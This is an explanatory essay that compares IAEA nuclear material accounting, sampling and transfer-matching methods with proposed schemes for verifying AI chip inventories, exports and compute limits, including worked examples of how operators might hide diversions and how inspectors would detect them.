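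North Korea did so within weeks. In a protest that the IAEA circulated as *Communication Dated 3 June 1994*, the country complained that inspectors were pursuing it over a tiny amount of plutonium while defending Japan over 70 kg. It did not mention that inspectors had regular access to the Japanese plant and knew about the holdup, whereas North Korea had refused them access to two suspected waste stores.

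After the disclosure, PNC agreed to shut the factory down, recover the powder and replace the old boxes, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. Kuperman and colleagues call this a partial resolution, because the remainder was still more than one significant quantity. The clean-out makes holdup by far the most likely explanation for most of the gap. But in 1994 the IAEA had only an explanation and an imprecise instrument. Getting better evidence took another two and a half years and required dismantling the production line, while the IAEA's goal was to detect the loss of this kind of material within one month.

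Operators can also add residue back to the books long afterwards. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* shows a gain of 11.8 kg of plutonium that year, listed as material unaccounted for. Most of it had stuck to glove-box equipment during fuel fabrication, and the operators added it to the accounts once they had instruments to measure it.

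### Honest books and false books

An operator can remove 8 kg of plutonium from a large plant without falsifying any records. The next count comes out 8 kg lower, MUF rises by 8 kg, and the operator relies on σ being so large that nobody will think the figure unusual. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". Poor instruments make it easier, so an operator who is slow to improve them may be careless or may want to hide a diversion.

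The alternative is to falsify the records. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with a declared 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the operator takes 80 g from every can. The operator still reports a closing inventory of 200 kg, so MUF is zero, and an inspector who only reads the paperwork finds nothing wrong. To detect the loss, the inspector has to measure some cans independently. If 20 cans chosen at random contain 1.92 kg on average, the shortfall is 0.08 kg a can, or 8 kg across all 100. This projected difference between the operator's figures and the inspector's is the D statistic, and the IAEA calls this method of concealment "diversion into D".

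If the operator has removed 4% of the material from each can, a detector with a random error of 5% can't establish the loss from one can. Over 20 cans, the error of the average falls to about 1.1%, and the inspector can detect the shortfall. If the detector's error is systematic, averaging doesn't help, and the inspector needs chemical analysis. If the operator instead empties four cans completely, even a crude detector will expose an empty can, provided the inspector picks one.

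An operator could also combine the methods, removing 4 kg openly and hiding another 4 kg behind false labels, so that neither test shows the full loss. The IAEA therefore recalculates the whole balance from its inspectors' measurements. The result equals MUF − D, where the differences that make up D have the same signs as the terms in the balance equation. In the example of the 100 cans, the operator has overstated PE by 8 kg. PE has a minus sign, so D is −8 kg, and the inspectors' balance is 0 − (−8) = 8 kg. If the operator combines the methods, the inspectors' balance includes both parts of the loss.

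### Counting objects

None of these statistics apply to a store of sealed fuel assemblies. The IAEA calls a plant an item facility if all its nuclear material stays in separate objects that nobody opens or alters there, as at most reactors. Someone counting 400 assemblies can make a mistake, but there is no measurement error, so MUF should be zero. Under the agency's glossary, any other result is a sign of a problem that should be investigated, and inspectors go through the records to find the wrong entry or the missing object.

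A data centre is an item facility in this sense. Suppose one starts the year with 20,000 AI chips and receives 2,000. Its records show that 1,000 left because the company shipped them elsewhere, returned them to the maker or scrapped them. The books therefore predict 21,000 chips, but a count finds 20,940:

MUF = 20,000 + 2,000 − 1,000 − 20,940 = 60

Sixty chips are about 0.3% of the total. At a reprocessing plant, a gap of 0.3% would be well within the expected error, and nobody could say which grams were missing. But each chip has a serial number, so the verifier can compare the list of chips that should be present with the list of those found and ask the company about each missing one. The explanation may be that a delivery clerk entered a box twice, or that a repair shop still has a tray of chips that nobody recorded sending out.

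The verifier should compare the lists even when the totals agree, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In this example, 75 chips might be absent while 15 that the company had recorded as scrapped are still in the racks. The totals would differ by 60, but comparing the lists would reveal 90 wrong entries. If 60 other chips had replaced missing ones, the totals would match.

Item accounting also depends on the items staying intact. A fuel assembly still counts as one assembly if half its rods have been replaced with steel, and a circuit board with a valid label still counts as one board if its processor has been removed. Someone therefore has to test the contents of at least a sample, which for a working chip could mean requesting a signed reply from it. The balance also cannot reveal a hidden sale if the chips stay in their racks.

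### Write-offs

Chip counts have no measurement error that could hide a removal, so a company that has secretly sold 60 chips has to falsify something. It could overstate the closing count, but an independent count would expose that. It would be easier to list 35 of the sold chips as scrapped and 25 as returned under warranty.

| | Original records | With 60 false write-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Opening count (PB) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
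| Received (X) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Shipped, returned or scrapped (Y) | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Book inventory | 21,000 | 20,940 |
| Closing count (PE) | 20,940 | 20,940 |
| MUF | 60 | 0 |

The verifier can count every chip in the building, match every serial number and still find that the books balance, because the false entries are for chips that are no longer there to examine.

The IAEA has the same problem with nuclear waste. Its glossary calls entries for discards, transfers to waste, decay and corrections "MUF tuners", because an operator can use them to adjust MUF to any desired value if nobody checks them. Legitimate write-offs can also be very large. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) covers a 206 kg gap that had built up at another plant in Tokai, which reprocessed used fuel. The Japanese government attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive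 decay and 12 kg to discarded fuel tubes, which left 59 kg. It said the IAEA had endorsed the findings. Lyman found it unclear how anyone could have derived such precise figures, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. No evidence of diversion emerged, but the size of the remaining gap depended on estimates for material that was very hard to check.

A false warranty return is easier to expose than a false claim of scrapping, because it can be checked with the maker. The maker should have a record of receiving the chip, and would normally send a replacement or a refund. If the company also invents 25 replacements to make its story convincing, X rises by 25 and the gap of 25 reappears. Scrapping may leave no such records, especially if the company destroys its own equipment.

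Nuclear operators must support any claim that they have discarded plutonium with measurements. The standard agreement defines a "measured discard" as material that the operator has measured, or estimated from measurements, and disposed of so that it is no longer suitable for nuclear use. Waste that the operator keeps on site leaves the inventory but stays under safeguards. At Rokkasho, the safeguards design includes instruments that estimate the plutonium in each canister of solidified waste, and cameras along the route to prevent anyone from presenting the same canister twice.

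A chip scheme could copy most of this. The company would keep its dead chips in a sealed cage until a verifier had examined them, and then destroy them. Since a dead chip cannot sign a reply, the verifier would have to identify the processor itself by its physical markings, and keep or deface it so that the company could not submit it again under another number. Until then, the chips would stay in the accounts on a separate line.

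Checking every dead chip costs money, so a verifier might prefer to look for companies whose write-offs seem too high. This requires the statistics that item accounting had avoided. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of 20,000 chips fail in a normal year. The expected number is 600, and if failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 24. If a company also sold 60 chips and reported them as failures, a total of 660 would be 2.5σ too high and worth investigating. But if the verifier knows only that the normal rate is between 2.5% and 3.5%, anything from 500 to 700 failures is unremarkable, and the company can hide the 60 sales among them.

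If a chip recorded as scrapped ever returned a signed reply, that would expose the entry as false. But a buyer who wants to hide a smuggled chip can keep it off the verifier's network.

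## How much must be checked, and how quickly

No inspectorate has the staff to measure every item at every site each week, so the IAEA plans its effort around two numbers: how much missing material would matter, and how soon the agency would need to know about it.

### A bomb's worth and a deadline

The IAEA sets a significant quantity for each kind of nuclear material:

| Material | Significant quantity |
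|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural and depleted | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 t |

A weapon-maker could use plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium directly. The other materials would first have to go through an enrichment plant or a reactor, so their thresholds are higher. The figures allow for material lost during manufacture, so they are larger than the amount in a finished bomb.

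The deadline is based on the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and it excludes transport and final assembly. *The IAEA and its Safeguards System* (Zahradnik, 2011), an IAEA training slide deck, gives the agency's timeliness goals, which largely determine how often inspectors visit.

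| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Their pure compounds, and fresh fuel containing plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 12 months |

These goals leave a cheating state a fair amount of time. If it took plutonium metal the day after an inspection, it could have the weapon parts ready in ten days, almost three weeks before the next inspection was due.

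The goals also depend on what the agency knows about the rest of the country. Used fuel is a danger within three months only if the state has somewhere to separate the plutonium. For states where the IAEA has found no sign of hidden nuclear activity, Zahradnik's slides give a goal of twelve months instead of three for used fuel, and three months instead of one for fresh plutonium fuel at ordinary power reactors.

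### The dispute over eight kilograms

In August 1994 two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called on the IAEA to cut its thresholds for weapon-usable material about eightfold, to 1 kg for plutonium and 3 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, pointed out that the Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. They estimated that the same design with 3 kg would yield 1,000 tons, and that a skilled modern designer could get that yield from 1 kg. The United States had tested devices with 1 to 2 kg in 1951. Cochran and Paine also argued that a threshold should be well below one bomb's worth, because a state could take a little from each of several plants.

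The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, told the Wall Street Journal that the agency had known for some time that the figures were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said, adding that lower thresholds could easily double the $68 million the agency spent on inspections each year. The head of safeguards, Bruno Pellaud, wrote to Cochran and Paine that repeated reviews of the physics, the spread of weapons technology and the cost had not found enough reason for a change. He added that 8 kg is not a sharp cutoff, because safeguards have some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount.

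Outside experts disagreed about the plutonium figure. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted it cut to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake", because it wasn't clear that terrorists could build a bomb with so little. But IAEA safeguards are aimed at states, some of which have excellent engineers.

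Cochran argued again for lower thresholds in NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, but the IAEA's 2022 glossary still gives the old values. The critics seem to be right about the physics, as Kyd more or less conceded. A lower threshold would make little difference at a large reprocessing plant, where the material balance cannot reveal even a loss of 8 kg. It would make a great difference in a store of separate containers, where the threshold determines how many the inspector has to open.

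### How many drums to open

For a group of similar items, the IAEA calculates the size of its sample as:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

- N is the number of items in the group.
- D is the number of items a cheat would have to falsify to obtain the goal amount. It equals that amount divided by the content of one item, rounded up.
- β is the chance of missing the diversion that the inspector is willing to accept.
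- n is the number of items to check, rounded up.

If the inspector checks n of N items, the probability of missing a given falsified item is 1 − n/N, and the probability of missing all D of them is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. The approximation slightly overstates the chance of a miss, so the formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary.

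Suppose a store holds 500 drums of highly enriched uranium, each with 1 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity is 25 kg, so the operator would have to empty 25 drums. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, the inspector sets β at 0.05:

n = 500 × (1 − 0.05^(1/25)) = 56.5, or 57 drums

Under Cochran and Paine's threshold of 3 kg, D would be 3 and the inspector would have to measure 316 drums.

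The IAEA's usual detection levels are 90%, 50% and 20%, which in this store would mean checking 44, 14 or 5 drums. Even at the 20% level, an operator who faced four independent checks would have a 59% chance of being caught.

Suppose a company declares 100,000 AI chips, but 1,000 are missing. A verifier who makes 300 random checks has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 100 are missing, the verifier needs 2,952 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the missing share, so detecting a 1% loss takes about 300 checks whether the company has 100,000 chips or a million. But if the verifier wants to detect the loss of a fixed number of chips, such as 1,000, the sample has to grow with the stock. Detecting a loss of 1,000 among a million takes 2,992 checks.

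All these figures depend on the inspector choosing at random. If inspectors usually pick the drums nearest the door, the operator can empty the ones at the back. The operator must also not know the choice in advance. The IAEA's glossary describes operators borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection. This tactic is one reason the agency makes some visits unannounced or at short notice on random dates.

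The formula also assumes that measuring a defective item always reveals the defect. If an instrument detects an empty drum only half the time, the inspector must measure about twice as many drums, 113 instead of 57. A larger sample does not help if a fake passes every measurement.

American prosecutors have described something similar with chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly set out non-working replica servers, with makers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who read only the stickers could have checked every server without detecting the replicas.

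### Empty drums and short measures

The IAEA sorts defects by how much is missing from an item. A gross defect is an item with all or most of its material gone, a partial defect still has some fraction of it, and a bias defect lacks only a little. An operator who wants 25 kg from the store of 500 drums could obtain it in any of these ways:

| What the operator takes | Type of defect | Drums falsified | Drums to check for 95% | What the instrument must notice |
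|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from 25 drums | Gross | 25 | 57 | An empty drum |
| Half the contents of 50 drums | Partial | 50 | 30 | 500 g missing from 1 kg |
| 5% of every drum | Bias | 500 | 3 | 50 g missing from 1 kg |

If an operator steals a little material from many drums instead of a lot from a few, inspectors are more likely to sample a falsified drum but less likely to recognise it as falsified. Inspectors don't know which method the operator has used, so the IAEA takes quick, crude measurements of many items and slow, precise measurements of a few. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar division for chips, in which inspectors would screen by serial number and then confirm a chip's identity by switching it on and requesting a signed reply.

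For a chip, a gross defect would be an empty slot, a dummy board or a cheaper processor under a false label. A partial defect might be a server that holds six chips instead of eight, or a board that still works but has lost some of its memory. It is not possible to remove 5% of the material from each of 20,000 chips and make 1,000 new chips from it.

However, a company with 20,000 chips could quietly rent out 5% of every chip's computing time, giving the customer the equivalent of 1,000 chips. Every chip would still be in its declared rack with its declared owner. This would not be a defect under a rule about where chips are or who owns them, but it could be a serious one under a rule about who may use them, and counting the chips would not reveal it.

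### A significant quantity of chips

To use the sampling formula, a verifier has to decide how many missing chips would matter. Cochran and Paine disagreed with the IAEA by a factor of eight over plutonium, but both sides were estimating how much of the metal a bomb needs. Chips have no similar physical threshold.

Suppose the rule bans training an AI model with more than a certain amount of computation. The number of chips a cheat needs is then:

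chips = H / (a × T)

Here H is the banned amount of computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic; *a* is the number of operations one chip performs in a day; and T is the number of days the training lasts. Chips are usually compared with the H100, an AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, which performs about 10^15 operations a second. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 116,000 H100-days, which is about 3,900 chips for a month or 320 for a year. These are minimums because they assume that every chip always runs at full speed.

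Quantity and time are separate numbers for plutonium, but with chips, more time can make up for a smaller quantity. Nobody can make a bomb from too little plutonium by waiting longer, but a small cluster of chips can finish a large job if it runs long enough. A significant quantity for this kind of rule might therefore work better in chip-days than in chips, which would also imply a deadline for detecting missing chips. If 1,000 H100s disappeared the day after a check, they would need at least 116 days to complete the banned run, so a verifier who checked every three months would have one chance to notice they were missing before the run finished.

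The number of chips that must be checked also changes over time. If chips become three times as fast, a third as many can do the same computation. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that thresholds will have to fall to keep covering the same dangers. The IAEA has kept its 8 kg figure for plutonium for decades, but a figure for chips might need revising every year or two.

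Current proposals set very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft schemes, which would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of the schemes also limit the speed of a computing cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets the lowest of these speed limits and covers any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. A single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 server would exceed that.

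The choice has a huge effect on the amount of checking. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips. If a verifier had a complete list of them, and each counted as one H100, a 95% chance of finding a loss would take:

| Speed limit in the proposals | Roughly equal to | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (monitoring above this) | 16 H100s | 3.4 million |
| 10^17 FLOP per second (licence above this) | 100 H100s | 600,000 |
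| 10^18 FLOP per second (licence above this) | 1,000 H100s | 60,000 |
| 10^19 FLOP per second (ban above this) | 10,000 H100s | 6,000 |
| 10^20 FLOP per second (ban above this) | 100,000 H100s | 600 |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives no figure, because doing so could misleadingly suggest that some quantity is known to be especially significant. It also points to a practical lower limit, since a hundred high-end gaming cards have about the same computing power as 33 H100s. Anyone enforcing a limit of a few dozen chips would therefore also have to track gaming cards sold in ordinary shops.

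Under export controls, a single chip in a forbidden country can be a breach, but a regulator with a small staff still has to decide what scale of smuggling it must not miss. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, alleged cases of diverted or missing chips totalled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the computing power that China is estimated to have imported legally or made itself. Courts have not tested most of these allegations, and the true figure could be higher or lower. If they were all correct, about 200 random checks from a complete world list would have had a 95% chance of selecting at least one such chip. A small sample would therefore be enough to detect smuggling on that scale, provided the regulator had such a list and a check that a dummy server could not pass.

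### Random checks since 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early sampling scheme for chips, meant to catch forbidden training runs as well as hidden chips. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a fingerprint of the AI model in the chip's memory. Inspectors would choose chips at random from an ownership list and either visit them or have them sent to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number against the list, which would also show that the owner had not secretly sold it, then read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. Finding one chip used in a forbidden run would be enough to expose the run.

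The number of chips to check is calculated much as the IAEA calculates its samples, with an extra term for the chance that a chip has saved a fingerprint. If each chip in use saved one every ten days on average, about 95% of them would have at least one after a month. Shavit considered a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

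Several owners could defeat a check on any one of them by each contributing a few chips to a shared cluster. Suppose ten companies with 100,000 chips each contribute 100 to a secret cluster. A verifier who makes 300 checks at one company has only a 26% chance of finding a gap, but one who makes 300 at each company has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one large owner, which also addresses Cochran and Paine's worry about small thefts from several plants.

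The world now has about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, and the number of checks needed to catch a training run of a given size rises in proportion. Shavit expected this problem but argued that the largest runs would stay easy to catch because they use so many chips.

Later proposals mostly dropped the fingerprints and applied random checks to smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would give American officials more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposed random audits of a chip register, because a frontier training run needs too many chips to escape a sample. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, from the American think tank IAPS, calculates that 70 inspections a month per million chips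 would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that auditors visit larger sites more often. One visit can cover thousands of chips, so the number of inspections cannot be compared with a number of individual chips checked.

Avellar and Grunewald propose having owners send chips in for inspection. The US export control agency would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip by an established courier to a nearby American embassy or trade office, where staff would examine it and send it back. No regulator does this yet. A smuggler might manage to fly one chip back before the deadline, but would need quick access to every smuggled chip, since any of them might be picked next. The burden on honest owners looks small, given that staff at one American supercomputing centre already replaced about 0.45%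 of such chips each year because of faults.

### When every chip can reply

Remote attestation removes much of the need for sampling, because a computer can query 100,000 chips almost as easily as 300. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining such queries with a central register. The verifier measures how long each signed reply takes to arrive and uses the delay to calculate the maximum distance to the chip. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rough prototype for the H100 and that NVIDIA is working on its own version.

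Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips, of which 99,000 reply to queries and 1,000 do not. If the company has secretly sold 100 chips that no longer reply, all 100 are among the silent 1,000. The verifier needs to look for only 30 of the silent chips, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. Without the queries, the verifier would have to check 2,952 chips to have the same chance.

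The company could instead make the missing chips appear to reply, for example by copying their secret keys into another device. The 100 false entries would then be hidden among the 99,000 good replies, and the verifier would again need 2,922 physical checks. The verifier therefore still has to sample chips, mainly to confirm that the device replying is the declared chip. Shavit thought that remote replies would deter most owners, but not a well-resourced one with unlimited access to the hardware. However, most methods of breaking into a chip damage it, and an inspector could find the damage.

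Since this kind of cheating is much harder than selling a chip and leaving its slot empty, a verifier might accept a lower chance of detecting it on each visit. At the IAEA's 20% level, the verifier would need to check 221 of the replying chips.

Queries could run every day, so the speed of detection would depend mostly on how long the verifier waits before sending someone to inspect a chip that has stopped replying. If a company has a month to explain why 1,000 H100s stopped replying, it could use them to complete a quarter of a 10^25 FLOP training run before an inspector arrives.

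## Transfers: reports from both ends, matched with sensor data

A chip may stop replying because its owner has sold it and it is being shipped to the buyer. A verifier can't send an inspector after every such chip, but a dishonest owner could use a sale as cover for making chips disappear. However, the seller and the buyer both know about a transfer, so each can report it to the verifier separately.

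### Notice before packing

Under the standard safeguards text, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, a state must notify the agency of any planned export above one effective kilogram. This unit gives more weight to material that is closer to weapons use. For plutonium, it equals an ordinary kilogram. For uranium enriched to at least 1%, the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

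One effective kilogram is therefore about 1.2 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, 625 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which has its own fixed factor. An exporter can't avoid the rule by splitting a shipment, because smaller shipments to the same country within three months are added together.

The exporting state sends its notice after the contract is signed, normally at least two weeks before the material is packed. The notice identifies the material, its destination, and the dates and place of packing, so that inspectors have time to measure the material and seal the containers. The importing state sends its own notice so that inspectors can be there when the containers are opened. The agency may not delay the packing, the shipment or the unpacking.

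The two states also agree on the point at which responsibility passes from one to the other, which can be no later than arrival. If a crate disappears at sea, one of them is therefore responsible for it, and a significant delay in transit requires a special report. A country does not become responsible just because the material crosses its territory or travels on its ships. A chip scheme should probably not copy that exemption, because a freight company's warehouse in a third country would be a convenient place to redirect chips.

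### Pairing half a million reports

After a shipment, the sender's state reports a decrease and the receiver's state reports an increase. The IAEA pairs the two reports, a process it calls transit matching, and queries any report that has no partner. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) puts the annual volume at about 900,000 transactions, about 500,000 of them transfers. The agency's software could automatically match about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones, and staff had to work through the rest.

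Many unmatched reports have mundane causes. At a workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, officials practised on invented cases, including an export to a plant that had already closed and a ship that broke down and returned with its cargo after the exporter had reported the delivery. Nuclear-weapon states also report some transfers voluntarily, so one side may report a shipment while the other does not. Gilligan and colleagues object to cases staying open for months, years or even decades, and warn that older cases are harder to resolve. A backlog also makes a diversion easier to hide, because a missing receipt looks the same whether a clerk forgot to file it or the material never arrived.

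The shipper and receiver can also agree that a shipment took place but report different amounts. In an example from the IAEA glossary, the shipper declares 100 kg of uranium oxide in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg. The 5 kg gap is called the shipper/receiver difference. As with MUF, small gaps are normal, and accountants add them up over several periods.

To help the software match the two reports, the receiver should first give the shipper's figure and batch name, then correct the figure afterwards. A match is therefore weak evidence of the quantity, since a receiver who has only read the label will match perfectly. For this reason, each batch in a report carries a code that shows whether the holder measured it or relied on an earlier measurement. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, American importers fill in both the supplier's half of the transfer form and their own, so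 only a separate report from the exporting country can contradict the form.

Matching reports should be easier for chips than for nuclear material. A nuclear batch name has to be unique only within one material balance area and may change on arrival, whereas a chip can keep the same identifier for life. Any difference between the shipper's and receiver's reports would then be a list of particular chips instead of a weight.

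Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues (2019), in *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*, tried another remedy for mismatched reports of nuclear transfers: a distributed ledger, which is a database shared by several parties. Requiring the sender and receiver to approve a single entry would prevent many clerical mismatches, but they could still approve an entry for a delivery that never happened.

### The mailbox

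Routine reports can reach the IAEA up to two months after a transfer, by which time the receiver may have processed the material. At some plants, the operator therefore also makes a mailbox declaration. Every day, it records in a tamper-resistant computer, the mailbox, what has arrived, what it has produced and what it is about to ship. It also agrees to keep each item on site for a set number of days. Inspectors arrive at random with little or no warning, open the mailbox and check the entries against the items.

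The operator files its declarations before it knows whether an inspector will come, so the random checks also provide evidence about items that arrived and left while no inspector was there.

*Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a six-month trial in 1993 at a Westinghouse nuclear fuel factory. Each day, staff declared incoming uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies. IAEA inspectors arrived unannounced eight times, usually straight from Canada, where the agency has a regional office, and measured both cylinders and assemblies.

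The operator would like to ship its goods quickly, and the agency would like to make few trips. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated the trade-off for a uranium enrichment plant, aiming for a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity:

| Random inspections a year | Days the operator must hold each cylinder |
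|---|---|
| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

In every row, the number of inspections multiplied by the holding time is about 200, so halving the inspections nearly doubles the holding time. Boyer and colleagues thought both sides could accept 10 to 14 inspections.

They also wanted to use the mailbox to detect production that the operator had not declared at all. Suppose the plant secretly has 20% more capacity than its operator admits. It would need about 19 days to make a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium, and during that time undeclared cylinders would be connected to the machines. If the operator avoids the two weeks of the annual inventory, 351 days remain, and the chance that at least one of *r* random inspections falls on a day when those cylinders are present is:

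P = 1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

Thirteen inspections give a chance of just over 50%. Cameras would start recording when the inspectors announced themselves, in case the operator tried to disconnect the cylinders before the inspectors reached the hall. Boyer and colleagues write that the IAEA was then visiting such plants up to 17 to 21 times a year but had no means of detecting this kind of production.

### Permission to weld

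Once an operator has welded used fuel into a canister and put it into long-term storage, even a surprise visit the following week would be too late to check the contents without cutting the canister open. The IAEA therefore wants evidence of the contents before the canister is welded shut.

The IAEA has built software to match declarations with sensor data and uses it at a used-fuel facility at Chornobyl, in Ukraine. Alessandrello, Bertl and Mingrone describe it in *A Near Real Time System (NRTS) To Semi-automatically Verify The Activities*. The operator declares what it is doing, while unattended radiation instruments record the fuel. The software compares the two and, in less than two hours, can notify the inspectors and the operator that the readings support the declaration. The operator may then weld the canister.

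In a trial with real used fuel, the software automatically verified the filling and welding of a canister with an efficiency of almost 97%. That is good for keeping the work moving, but it doesn't measure how often the software would catch a false declaration. Measuring that would require someone to submit false declarations on purpose. Inspectors also attended at least part of the trial in person. Chornobyl NPP (2020), the plant's operator, records that they were present when the second canister went into its concrete store that December.

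The arrangement also depends on a working data link. In 2022, during the Russian invasion, remote safeguards data from Chornobyl stopped reaching IAEA headquarters in Vienna for two months. According to Republic World (2022), the IAEA announced in May that the link was fully working again, after it had sent inspectors and technicians to the site.

Finland plans to use the same approach for fuel that it will bury more than 400 metres underground. *Near Real Time System (NRTS) for Safeguards Data Evaluation* (Alessandrello, Ariciogullari and colleagues, 2024) describes software that would match sensor data with the operator's declarations and involve inspectors only at key decision points. *Remote Near Real-Time Data Analysis and Decision-Making in EPGR Safeguards* (Murtezi, Zein and colleagues, 2023) analyses what could go wrong. It notes that approvals have to arrive in time to keep the process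 running, and lists fallback options for when inspectors cannot give approval.

The Finnish system has no operating record yet. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva completes test transport at encapsulation plant* (2026), the facility received its licence in October 2026, and its operator has since practised with an empty transport cask. The operator plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year, or about one every six days, so inspectors should have time to look into a failed match. They would have much less time at a busy chip recycler.

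### A thousand chips from factory to shredder

A scheme for chips can combine the nuclear procedures. Suppose a maker sells 1,000 AI chips to a distributor, which sells them to a data centre. Three years later, the data centre sells them to a second owner, who eventually sends them to a scrapyard. No regulator runs such a scheme. A real consignment would often also pass through a server maker, which would add another pair of reports.

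| Step | Sender files | Receiver files | Reading that could test it | Mismatch that would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker packs the chips | Advance notice with 1,000 identifiers | Notice of expected arrival | Signed replies during final factory tests | A listed chip that never replied |
| Chips travel to the distributor's warehouse and wait there | Dispatch | Receipt, then daily mailbox entries | NONE: powered off | A receipt for fewer or different chips |
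| Distributor delivers to the data centre | Dispatch | Receipt, then installation | NONE until the chips are switched on; then identity and location | Chips that never reply, or reply from elsewhere |
| Data centre sells the chips, which stay in their racks | Sale | Purchase | Identity and location, but not the owner | A sale that only one party reports |
| Second owner moves the chips to its own building | Removal from the old site | Arrival at the new site | NONE during the move; then location | A late arrival, or a reply from the old site after departure |
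| Scrapyard destroys the chips | Dispatch for scrap | Receipt, then destruction | A last reply from working chips; NONE from dead ones | Fewer chips received than sent |

The first long gap in data from the chips starts when the maker packs them and ends when the data centre switches them on, perhaps months later. The distributor may never open the boxes. If it copies the maker's list into its receipt, the two reports will match even if some boxes are empty. A chip receipt should therefore include a code, similar to the measurement codes in nuclear reports, that shows whether the receiver counted boxes, scanned the labels or switched on the chips.

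A mailbox would suit the distributor's warehouse because it works when the chips have no power. Suppose the distributor holds each consignment for 14 days and an inspector comes on 14 random days a year. The chance that at least one visit happens while a given consignment is in the warehouse is 1 − (1 − 14/365)^14, or about 42%. The inspector could then open a sample of boxes and switch on the chips. The distributor would dislike the wait, since 1,000 high-end chips cost tens of millions of dollars and lose value as newer models appear.

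The best test comes when the data centre switches the chips on. Suppose the distributor reports sending 1,000 chips and only 985 respond. If the data centre has signed for 985, the two companies disagree about 15 specific chips, and the distributor has to show that it delivered them. If the data centre has signed for all 1,000, it has to produce the other 15 or explain where they went. A careful buyer would therefore want to file in two stages, acknowledging the boxes on delivery and the chips once they have responded. The scheme could transfer responsibility to the buyer at the second stage, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks so that the buyer couldn't leave the seller responsible indefinitely.

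In an ordinary sale, a buyer that has paid for 1,000 chips has a good reason to report a shortage, so its receipt is useful evidence. But if the buyer and seller both want to send the chips to a forbidden customer, they have the same reason to lie, and their reports will agree. The verifier then has to detect the diversion by checking whether the chips reply from the declared site, or by having someone visit it.

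When the data centre sells the chips without moving them, the replies do not change. The verifier could send the buyer a random number and ask for it back signed by each chip. A correct answer would show that the buyer can run software on the chips, but a customer who rents them by the hour can do that too, so the verifier would still need both parties' reports and the contract to establish ownership.

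If the second owner then moves the chips, the verifier can compare the gap in the sensor data with the time the declared journey should take. A two-day truck journey doesn't explain a four-week gap. As with nuclear shipments, the owner should have to file a special report after a long delay, without waiting for the verifier to ask.

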